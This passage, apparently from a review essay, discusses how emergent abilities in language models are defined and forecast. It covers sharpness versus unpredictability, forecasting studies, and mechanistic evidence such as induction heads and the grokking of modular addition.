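Sharpness and unpredictability often go together, but either can occur without the other. Schaeffer and colleagues treat them as the two defining properties of emergent abilities, drawing on Wei and colleagues' definition and on Ganguli and colleagues, who wrote that performance on a task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". An emergence score measures how steeply a scaling curve rises, but it cannot show whether the rise was predictable.

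| | Predictable | Unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Small Transformers learn to continue a repeated sequence | PaLM learns to tell word senses apart |
| Gradual | GPT-3 improves at trivia | Language models get better at predicting which defendants will reoffend |

The trivia scores improve steadily, but the repeated-sequence ability appears very abruptly during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that in the public Pythia models, the advantage in predicting repeated random sequences rose from 0.02 to 9.7, in units of loss, between about 1 billion and 2 billion training tokens. Yet Howe could forecast the same jump in small networks from an earlier change inside them.

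GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, the test of word senses, when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM, which like GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, jumped above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

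Ganguli and colleagues give an example of an ability that improved gradually but was unpredicted. They asked language models whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Accuracy increased with model size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's false positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. They believe that nobody should use language models to predict reoffending, and they chose the task to show that a harmful ability can appear without anyone looking for it. They loosely call its appearance abrupt, although they describe accuracy as increasing with size and the bias as rising smoothly.

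The published definitions admit different cells of the table:

| Definition | Sharp, predictable | Sharp, unpredicted | Gradual, predictable | Gradual, unpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, one sentence: absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, all three conditions | Yes, if extending the small models' scores would have missed it | Yes | No | No |
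| Schaeffer and colleagues: sharp and unpredictable | No | Yes | No | No |
| Steinhardt: qualitative change from an increase in scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bommasani and colleagues: not explicitly trained for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers's weak emergence, if "unexpected" means surprising to researchers | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Every definition admits sharp, unpredicted jumps. Researchers who discuss only those cases can therefore use different definitions without noticing.

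### Unpredictable by what method?

A claim that an ability is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies the forecasting method, the information used, how far ahead the forecast extends and how much error is acceptable. The GPT-3 forecasts below show why all four matter. They extend a straight line through the scores of the six smallest models, plotted against the logarithm of model size.

| Task | Forecast for 13 billion parameters | Actual | Forecast for 175 billion parameters | Actual |
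|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 57.5% | 89% | 71.2% |
| Three-digit addition | 1.0% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 80.4% |

The trivia forecast is within 2 points for a model twice the size of the largest one used, but it is off by 18 points for a model 26 times the size. If errors of up to 10 points are allowed, trivia is predictable for the smaller of these two models but not the larger. The addition forecast for 13 billion parameters would also count as a success under that limit, although the actual score was eight times the forecast. Only the forecast for the largest model's addition score fails under any reasonable limit.

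Snell and colleagues specify all four elements. Finetuning had made an ability appear in weaker models, and their method fits a formula to how far this starting point shifts with different amounts of finetuning data. They then extend the formula down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The forecasts used information from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored at or near chance when prompted. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually began.

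By this standard they could forecast MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, they needed about half. But the allowed error is generous. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, lowering a loss of 2.0 by 0.1 takes nearly three times the compute. On the two harder tasks, a forecaster who guessed that the ability was about to appear might also have met the standard.

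### Forecasting addition with better information

A straight line is a poor choice of curve for a score that cannot pass 100%. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived a more suitable one, which is essentially the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues use for exact match:

P(N) = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, c reflects the difficulty of the task and α is the speed of improvement. Fitting this curve to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition gives very different forecasts for the largest model, depending on which smaller models the forecaster uses:

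| Models used | Forecast for 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 125 million and 6.7 billion | 2.7% |
| All seven smaller models | 10% |
| 6.7 billion and 13 billion | 82% |

The last forecast nearly matches the model's actual score of 80.4%. But it relies on two points, and a forecaster in 2020 would have had little reason to trust them over all seven. The published scores arguably contained the information needed for a good forecast, but it was hard to know how to use it.

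Forecasters can get more information from the probability that small models give to correct answers. Wei asked in 2023 whether someone could forecast a large model's loss on a task from the losses of smaller models, and then convert that loss into an exact-match score. Hu and colleagues tried something very similar that year. They had each model answer a question up to 100,000 times, stopping when it got the answer right, which let them detect success rates of around one in 100,000. When a model never succeeded on a question, they used its loss on the correct answer instead.

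Researchers used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It solved 5.990%, making this their most accurate forecast. Using the same method, they forecast a score of 0.31% on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that researchers often cite as emergent, and the actual score was 0.26%. Forecasting the early, nearly invisible part of the curve this well is impressive, but the largest model was still far from being able to do the task, so the experiment did not forecast a jump in usefulness.

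More precise measurement would probably not have made the addition forecast accurate. Brown and colleagues' 2,000 sums were already enough to show small models scoring between 0.15% and 0.9%, but α then rose. It was about 0.08 between the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models, then 0.97 and 0.93 over the next two increases in model size. Hu and colleagues call such a rise in α "accelerated emergence", and found it in five of eight tasks that test in-context learning on unusual patterns. They fitted those curves after the fact and did not claim to forecast them.

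Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several circuits that can do the same task, each improving at its own speed, and that the best one determines the score. Suppose GPT-3 had a slow and a fast route to the answer. Extending the fast route's trend back to the 2.7-billion-parameter model suggests that it would have got about one sum in 50,000 right by that route, while blind guessing gets one in 2,000. Sampling more answers would measure the total success rate more precisely, but it could not distinguish correct answers found by the fast route from lucky guesses. The second route is only a hypothesis here, and Hu and colleagues call their test of it superficial.

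Measurements inside the network might reveal such a route before it affects the score. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their seeds. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the best forecast before a run started was a range of 1,750 steps. This ability depends on a component that attends to the previous token, and that component formed earlier in each run. Howe used half the runs to calibrate a forecast of when the ability would appear, based on when the component formed. The forecast intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the actual time in all 15 of the other runs. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

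Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new networks. The forecasts held in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. They failed on a language Howe designed so that attending to the previous token was useful even without the ability. The component formed in all ten runs in which the network could not develop the ability, causing a false alarm each time. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign in the network's behaviour. These are preliminary results by one author on tiny networks. The method requires a known precursor, so to use it on three-digit addition, researchers would first have to find which component forms before that ability.

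### The "thus" in the 2022 definition

In their abstract, Wei and colleagues infer that because an ability is absent in smaller models, it cannot be predicted "simply by extrapolating" their performance. The inference holds when the smaller models all score at chance, but extrapolating from flat scores would miss any later change, even one with a regular cause.

Their introduction makes the much stronger claim that performance on some tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time". It omits the word "simply" and the reference to extrapolation, which limited the earlier claim to a particular method and particular information. Schaeffer and colleagues then describe the abilities as appearing at "seemingly unforeseeable model scales". Someone reading these statements in order could easily mistake the failure of one simple method for a limit on all forecasting.

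The random graph is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because its sharp jump can be predicted. If a graph passes only when its largest cluster holds at least half the points, the score jumps from zero at a mean degree of 1.39. That value can't be found by extrapolating from the zero scores of sparser graphs, but it can be found by solving the equation for the size of the largest cluster.

A developer who looks only at scores will get no warning from a flat curve. To show that no method could have forecast an ability, a researcher would have to rule out methods that use other information, including methods nobody has invented. Even a proof that an ability can be derived only by simulation would not be enough, because forecasters can rely on regularities they cannot derive, as developers do when they use a scaling law to predict loss.

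### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, because lower loss tends to go with better performance on average. But a company cannot tell in advance which abilities a larger model will have or what harms it will cause, so it can be confident about building the model while knowing little about the effects of releasing it.

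Their comparison of single abilities to daily weather also supports the relative view of unpredictability. Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's temperature quite well by using measurements of pressure and wind instead of extending a line through past temperatures. Their forecasts are less accurate for days further ahead.

Writers on emergence often conflate three claims about surprise, one of which concerns the size of a jump. A forecaster may know that a model will gain an ability without knowing how good the model will be at it. Forecasts of size work best for abilities at which models already do better than chance. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast such abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions and measured, for instance, how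 often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices. When they used these measures to extrapolate accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute, the error was about half that of forecasts from loss or compute alone. But they also cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

Another claim concerns where the jump happens, either in scale or during training. Snell and colleagues made forecasts of this, as did Howe, but neither method is designed to predict how high the score will go. Their successes therefore don't show that GPT-3's 80% was predictable. Berti and colleagues report work that used simpler proxy tasks as predictors and found emergent abilities harder to forecast than others, but "not entirely unpredictable".

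The remaining claim is that an ability can be unpredictable because nobody had thought of the task. Before Ganguli and colleagues tested recidivism prediction, even a forecaster with a perfect method would have had no reason to apply it to that question. Better curve-fitting doesn't help, because it requires a named task and usually some test questions. CSET makes the same point about abilities "that we didn't think to measure in the first place". This kind of surprise can occur whether performance improves gradually or jumps.

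### Deciding before training

One could reply that a method invented later does not help a developer who has to decide now whether to train a larger model. Wei emphasises this practical side, calling the difference between behaviours that developers can and cannot forecast "night and day".

This reply is fairly strong. Schaeffer and colleagues found smoother measures of arithmetic only after the jumps were known, and CSET doubts that researchers can easily find such measures in advance for complicated tasks. Its example is a RAND experiment in which groups with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. No obvious smooth measure would show at what scale a model starts to help with that planning. Forecasting range is also a problem. The largest GPT-3 took 13 times the compute of the next largest, while Snell and colleagues could look ahead only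 by a factor of two to four. Their one forecast nearer the frontier of the time was that Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check it because Meta had released no Llama 2 model of that size. Howe's forecasts are more precise, but they arrive after training has begun, so a developer could use them to stop a run but not to decide whether to start it.

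Random seeds also limit prediction. If two training runs with the same setup but different seeds can differ in whether they acquire an ability, as in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, then before training we can predict only the probability that a model will acquire it.

The reply justifies saying that an ability is unpredictable with current methods, as far ahead as a developer needs. That claim depends on what forecasters can do at a particular date, so it can stop being true while the model stays the same. It also applies to abilities that improve gradually. According to CSET, researchers in forecasting competitions that Steinhardt organised greatly underestimated in 2021 how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate.

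Sharpness and unpredictability cause separate problems for someone preparing for a dangerous ability. If the ability improves gradually, developers who test for it can find a weak version before a strong one, even if nobody forecast it. If it arrives sharply, the first model to show it may already be good at it, so developers need a forecast to be warned in advance.

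## Can emergence be defined by what changes inside the network?

Definitions based on scale, sharpness or unpredictability rest on test scores, so researchers can apply them without looking inside a model. Krakauer and colleagues think that scores alone cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. They would call an ability emergent only when a model succeeds at a task because it has formed new coarse-grained representations, which replace many details with a few summary variables.

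The summary variables also have to make the details unnecessary. In a language model, the details are the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. If M stands for the summary variables, W for the weights and activations, and Y for the model's behaviour, then M screens off W when

P(Y | M, W) = P(Y | M)

Someone who knows M can then predict the behaviour as well as someone who also knows W. Krakauer and colleagues give the everyday example that people can often predict what someone will do from that person's beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about neurons.

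The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. M could be the model's answer or a complete copy of its weights, and either would predict the answer perfectly. For a model that never makes a mistake in addition, the rule "it gives the correct sum" also predicts every answer, as it does for a pocket calculator. Krakauer and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring variables inside the network that are far fewer than the details they replace and that form the mechanism behind the behaviour. Good internal variables should also predict things that the rule about correct sums does not, such as the mistakes the model will make if someone damages part of it.

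Under Bedau's definition of weak emergence, any shortcut around simulation counts against emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues require a shortcut. A compact algorithm inside a network would therefore meet their main requirement.

### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them typically hold when a system is emergent:

1. Scaling: adding more generic parts produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
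2. Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: what the system learned on one task lets it solve different ones.

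The first two sound like Wei and colleagues' definition, but both require a new organisation as well as a change in size or a jump. Krakauer and colleagues therefore reject double descent as evidence of emergence. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, but simple regression models with no hidden structure to reorganise show the same pattern. Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard on an image-processing network. At the peak of the double descent curve, the network's weights changed from one type of statistical distribution to another, and Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability.

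The fifth condition is much looser. A model that solves new tasks from a few examples in its prompt seems to meet it, and researchers can check this without examining the network. But Krakauer and colleagues also say that any claim of emergence must "at minimum" identify coarse-grained variables. The list therefore makes more sense as five kinds of evidence for such a claim than as five separate ways to qualify.

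### Systems that learn from rich data

Krakauer and colleagues ask for more evidence of emergence in a knowledge-in system, such as a trained network, than in a knowledge-out system, such as a crystal. They do so because a knowledge-in system extracts its structure from a complex environment, as brains and economies also do.

A flock of birds is one of their knowledge-in examples. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock steers around obstacles. Evolution shaped the birds, so we can't tell from the steering alone how much of it comes from their interaction. A convincing claim of emergence needs a description of what each bird does, what the flock does, and how the first produces the second.

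The concern with a language model is that its network may hold a very detailed copy of patterns in its training text. In the extreme case, its internal variables would match every variable in the data, and it would have no coarse-grained model. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the more information language already contains about the world, the weaker a claim of emergence becomes.

They also write that people would hardly call a global property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Taken strictly, this would exclude everything a language model can do. But their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include Hopfield's memory network, whose connection strengths came from the memories it had to store. Training alone therefore cannot disqualify a property, and the question is whether training leaves behind a mechanism with a short description.

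### Three tests

Berti and colleagues turn the proposal into three questions about an ability: whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks it, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. A circuit is a small set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and it is low-dimensional if a few numbers describe its state. It screens off the weights if, once its state is known, also knowing the weights would not improve predictions of the behaviour.

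Passing the first test alone proves little, because a network can contain information that it does not use. Dong and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues review, trained simple classifiers to predict features of a model's response, such as its length and number of reasoning steps, from the model's internal state before it began responding. The classifiers had some accuracy in models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but this does not show that the models use this information to plan.

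The second test is also weak by itself. Deleting a network's first layer would ruin nearly all of its abilities, but that doesn't mean the layer contains a mechanism for each of them. The third test is whether the proposed mechanism is enough to account for the behaviour once the other details are set aside.

Berti and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested in this way. The table gives scores for the cases researchers have studied most closely.

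| Ability | Does a small mechanism track it? | Does intervening change behaviour? | Does the mechanism screen off the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern (small networks) | Yes | Yes | Shown only in a simplified setting |
| In-context learning in general (large models) | Correlation only | Indirect evidence | Not shown |
| Copying and similar tasks (Pythia) | Yes, but spread over many components | Yes | Not shown |
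| Modular addition (tiny networks) | Yes | Yes | Approximately |
| Predicting legal Othello moves | Disputed | Weak evidence | Not shown |
| Following abstract rules (2 billion to 72 billion parameters) | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

### Continuing a pattern

The circuit for continuing a repeated pattern consists of attention heads, components that let a network use earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Each head's attention pattern specifies how much it takes from each earlier token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described how two heads in different layers work together.

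Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and the name "Ada" appears again later. The first head adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". The second head, called the induction head, looks for a token marked as following the current one. It finds "Lovelace" and makes the network more likely to produce that word next. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the network cannot just be recalling common phrases.

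Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 Transformers throughout training. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, which shows how much the network benefits from more preceding text. This measure is broader than the few-shot tasks that Wei and colleagues used. In models with more than one layer, most of the benefit appeared during a short period early in training, when the induction heads also formed. Barez and colleagues put the period at roughly 2.5 billion to 5 billion training tokens.

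Removing the induction heads from small trained networks greatly reduced in-context learning. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows the trained network needs the heads, but not that their formation created the ability. A second intervention by Olsson and colleagues addressed that question by altering the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer networks, which otherwise never develop this kind of in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper networks acquired it earlier than usual.

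The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only networks, but as medium and correlational in large models. So many things change during the training of a large model that something else could have caused both the induction heads and the in-context learning.

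In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers trained small Transformers to choose the right label using examples in the prompt, and the networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy only to 99.98%. The first layer's main role was therefore to supply information to the induction heads in the second layer.

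### Borrowing attention from a later model

Language models trained on ordinary text show a similar change. Baherwani and colleagues had found that Pythia models learn at random times in training to continue a repeated sequence, and they asked what changes inside a model when it succeeds. They tested four simple tasks with one prompt each, and counted the ability as present when the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. They then found the first saved checkpoint that succeeded, which usually came 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, after the previous one.

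To find the cause, they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with its pattern from the later checkpoint. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token the model needed to copy.

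The experiment shows that the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right place. However, it probably makes the mechanism look neater than it is. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads that had the largest effects on the same prompt they were testing. The borrowed attention patterns also came from a model processing that prompt, so they pointed the earlier model to the relevant tokens, which is a large part of solving a copying task.

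The heads also varied from one prompt to another. In seven copies of the 410-million-parameter model, two prompts for the same copying task shared an average of six of their top 16 heads, compared with one or two expected by chance. In one copy they shared only two. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that one circuit may do the copying while other circuits control when it is used. If so, a mechanism for the whole ability would have to include more than the 16 heads found for any one prompt.

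Baherwani and colleagues tested the importance of attention more directly by training small networks from scratch on an artificial task. Given 16 random bits, a network had to work out, for each output, whether a particular set of eight of the bits contained an odd number of 1s. An ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but one whose attention was nudged towards the correct bits learned the task in under 1,000. This suggests that nearly all the difficulty of this task lay in learning which bits to attend to. It is unknown whether the same holds for complex abilities, because the language models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary.

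### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of a mechanism comes from networks too small to be language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

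Nanda and colleagues worked out what one network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. For inputs a and b, it gives each candidate answer c a score of approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The coefficients αₖ are the weights of the five waves. If c is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1, so the waves reinforce each other.

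One frequency would not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's cosine of 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. If all five waves had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong answer would score about 1.4.

The mechanism does well on all three tests. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced all 1.4 million of the network's output scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer, with values from the formula, using five fitted coefficients. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and substituting it lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

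The lower loss shows that the details the formula leaves out slightly hurt performance on the task. It does not show that the formula predicts the network perfectly, because the loss compares scores with the correct answers, not with the network's own scores. The weights still help predict the network's exact scores, since they account for the other 5% of the variation. The formula therefore screens off the weights almost completely for correct answers, but only approximately for the network's full output.

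Other networks can do the same task differently. Transformers usually use between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), while one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which for a modulus of 113 means all 56 distinct frequencies. Changing the training settings can also produce different circuits. If emergence depends on finding a compressed mechanism, addition could count as emergent in a network that uses a few frequencies but not in one that uses all 56, even though both add perfectly.

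The result also depends on favourable conditions, since researchers can check all 12,769 inputs and the task has an exact mathematical structure. Barez and colleagues caution that existing numerical results about grokking have not been shown to apply to the training of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the training settings.

### Board positions and abstract rules

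Othello shows clearly what screening off could mean in a more complicated task. The legal moves depend only on the board position and whose turn it is, so together these screen off the earlier moves. If two games reach the same position by different moves and the same player is next, the legal moves are the same.

Researchers trained a Transformer on sequences of legal moves in a board game, without showing it the board. Krakauer and colleagues report that it formed a compressed internal representation of the board, which seemed to influence its predictions. They call this a possible case of emergence through compression, even though the experiment did not involve scaling.

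A later study challenged the idea of a compact board model, claiming that the network relied on a large "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that are each useful in some situations. If so, the network's mechanism may not be low-dimensional. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the board representation affects the network's predictions, so they do not count the ability as definitely emergent. A representation with no such effect would fail the second test even if it were compact.

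A third test would give the network pairs of games that reach the same position by different routes. If its predictions depended only on the board and the player to move, they would match. Any consistent difference would mean the network was still using information about the route.

The evidence is stronger for the mechanism that Yang and colleagues described in 2025. They studied, among other tasks, rules such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. For example, a prompt might show "cat pen cat" and "sun map sun", then ask for the word after "key cup". Berti and colleagues describe three stages:

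- Heads in early layers represent "key" as A and "cup" as B, based on their positions in the pattern.
- Heads in the middle layers work out that the next item should be A.
- Heads in later layers look up which word A stands for and produce "key".

A simple classifier could identify A and B from the internal representations with more than 98% accuracy, even for words that were not used to train it. At this stage, the network had discarded the word's identity and kept its role in the pattern, which is literally coarse-graining. Yang and colleagues also changed parts of the network to find which heads affected its answers. They found the same three-stage mechanism in three tasks and three model families (Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1), in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

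Four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust heads of the first type and did poorly on the rule task. Berti and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may itself appear only above some scale or amount of training data. The comparison cannot show whether scale or data is responsible, because GPT-2 is an older family trained on different text, and its largest version is nearly as large as the smallest model that succeeded. A clearer test would compare models of different sizes from one family, some with the mechanism and some without it.

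### Has anyone shown screening off?

To test screening off, researchers could build a simplified model from the summary variables alone and check whether it gives the same answers as the network, including the wrong ones. They could also change other details of the network while keeping the summary variables fixed, and check whether its behaviour stays the same. Nanda and colleagues' formula comes close to the first test. For larger models, most of the evidence is about which parts are necessary.

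The closest approach to a proof concerns induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a modified Transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of its parameter space while it learns a minimal in-context task, so 19 numbers are enough to determine all its weights. In the experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the input length. A few variables therefore described both the mechanism and its formation, but the result covers only this task and architecture.

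Experiments on full-size models show that some detail can be discarded, but they don't identify the variables that matter. Berti and colleagues review experiments in which Liu and colleagues stored the parameters of Llama models less precisely. The models kept most of the abilities tested at 4 bits per parameter, which allows only 16 values, but accuracy often fell almost to chance at 2 bits. Even at 4 bits each, 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 gigabytes, so the rounded parameters are still far from a short description of the model.

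The loss is a much shorter summary, a single number. It predicted task performance well among Du and colleagues' closely matched models, but it can miss important differences. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues continued training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to adapt them to languages such as Basque. One copy saw only the new language, and the other also saw some English. Their losses on the new language ended up almost equal, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points.

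Researchers who agree that emergence depends on internal processes may still define it differently. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, requires order to arise from local rules that every part of the system applies in parallel, without central coordination. Wei tested this with a grid of cells with 18,658 parameters, which learned to judge whether arithmetic expressions were well formed. The only training signal was whether each expression was valid.

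The grid developed an internal pattern that correlated with the grammatical structure of the expressions (r ≈ 0.71). It correctly classified unseen expressions of up to 1,000 tokens, though its training examples had at most 12. However, it failed on expressions with deeper brackets until Wei included more of them in training. This definition requires local rules, but a Transformer's attention lets distant tokens affect each other directly. No ability of an ordinary language model could therefore be emergent under this definition, however compact the mechanism behind it.

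### When the inside changes first

Changes inside a network do not always coincide with changes in its behaviour. Grokking is the best-documented example. Nanda and colleagues tracked the formation of the adding mechanism using restricted loss, calculated with only the key frequencies, and excluded loss, calculated without them. Both changed continuously before the network began to answer unseen problems correctly.

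Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises its training examples, then builds the general mechanism while still relying on memory. Finally, weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, removes the memorised solution. The sudden rise in accuracy comes in this last phase, after the general mechanism has formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised solution, which had hampered the general one.

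Krakauer and colleagues' definition requires both successful performance and a new internal representation, so by that definition the ability would emerge at the end of this process. The representation existed earlier, but the network could not yet use it well enough to succeed. If emergence meant only the internal change, it would have been gradual and would have started thousands of training steps before.

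Other internal structures form before the abilities they support. Barez and colleagues describe work on language models that fill in missing words. In these models, attention heads that follow grammatical relations appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these heads delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and accuracy then rose rapidly.

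A sudden jump in performance may also happen without any single sudden change inside the network. Barez and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiments on induction heads, many heads developed gradually and their contributions mostly added together. A researcher looking for the one component that switched on at the jump might therefore find none, even with a correct account of the mechanism.

These mismatches are a problem for anyone who treats a jump as evidence of internal reorganisation, but not for the definition Krakauer and colleagues propose, which concerns the mechanism itself rather than how quickly it formed. Timing matters more when the mechanism is used as a warning. Researchers identified the key frequencies in the finished network, then used them to measure its earlier stages. Barez and colleagues say nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this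 way, although Howe's forecasts in small networks were an exception.

### When the mechanism is messy

A useful ability need not have a compact mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who traced computations in a language model and found "massive complexity" even in simple contexts. The researchers concluded that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph seemed able to describe the mechanisms faithfully. If that is true of most abilities, most will fail a test that requires a few summary variables, however well the model performs.

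Suppose two models each solve 80% of three-digit additions. One adds column by column and carries digits, while the other uses thousands of rules that each cover a few kinds of sum. Only the first would clearly satisfy Krakauer and colleagues' definition, but a person who needs answers to problems like those in the test has no reason to prefer either model. Similarly, a developer worried about a dangerous ability has to take it seriously whichever mechanism produces it.

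Krakauer and colleagues accept that the second model can add. They distinguish capability from emergence, and both from emergent intelligence, which they define as the use of a few adaptable concepts to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator can be far more accurate than a person without that flexibility. On their view, some abilities may come from adding more rules and facts, while others require a change in how the network is organised. They admit that they cannot yet say in advance which tasks require such a change.

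This answers the charge that their definition ignores real abilities, but leaves two practical problems. They do not say how short a description must be, and a mechanism with five, 500 or 5 million variables could be much smaller than the network it describes. A failed search also cannot prove that no short description exists, since another researcher may find one later.

The evidence on multi-digit addition still falls well short of showing screening off. Berti and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found signs of digit-by-digit calculation in language models. Intermediate results appeared in the hidden layers, with an important change at around the tenth layer, though the models had trouble with longer calculations. To show screening off, researchers would need to recover the digits and carries from the network, calculate an answer from those alone, and check that it matched the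 model's answer even when the model was wrong. Outside researchers cannot do this for the GPT-3 models in the original scaling curve, because OpenAI has not released their weights.

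## Which abilities count as emergent under each definition?

Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is the standard example of an emergent ability, although nobody has shown that it depends on a new organisation inside the network. The table applies six definitions to addition and to five other cases that researchers have called emergent or used as contrasts.

A case meets the scale-based definition if models in one family score near chance below some size and well above chance beyond it. It is sharp if most of the improvement falls within a narrow range of scale under any reasonable scoring rule. It is unpredicted if the forecasts available at the time missed it. "Not trained for" means developers did not target the ability and the training text did not teach it directly. The last two columns use Bedau's definition of weak emergence, under which a property can be derived only by simulation, and Krakauer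 and colleagues' requirement that the network contain new summary variables. "Disputed" means the verdict depends on how one reads the definition or which evidence one trusts.

| Case | Scale-based | Sharp | Unpredicted | Not trained for | Weakly emergent | Internal reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Not shown |
| MMLU exam questions | Within one family | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Not shown |
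| Chain-of-thought prompting | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Yes in 2022, no now | Yes | Not shown |
| In-context learning | Disputed | During training only | Yes in 2020 | Disputed | Yes | Partly shown |
| Othello board representation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Fluent text | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly shown |

### Addition and exam questions

Whether a model's ability to add improves sharply with scale depends on how its answers are scored. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but that text contained sums, so whether GPT-3 was trained to add depends on what "trained" means.

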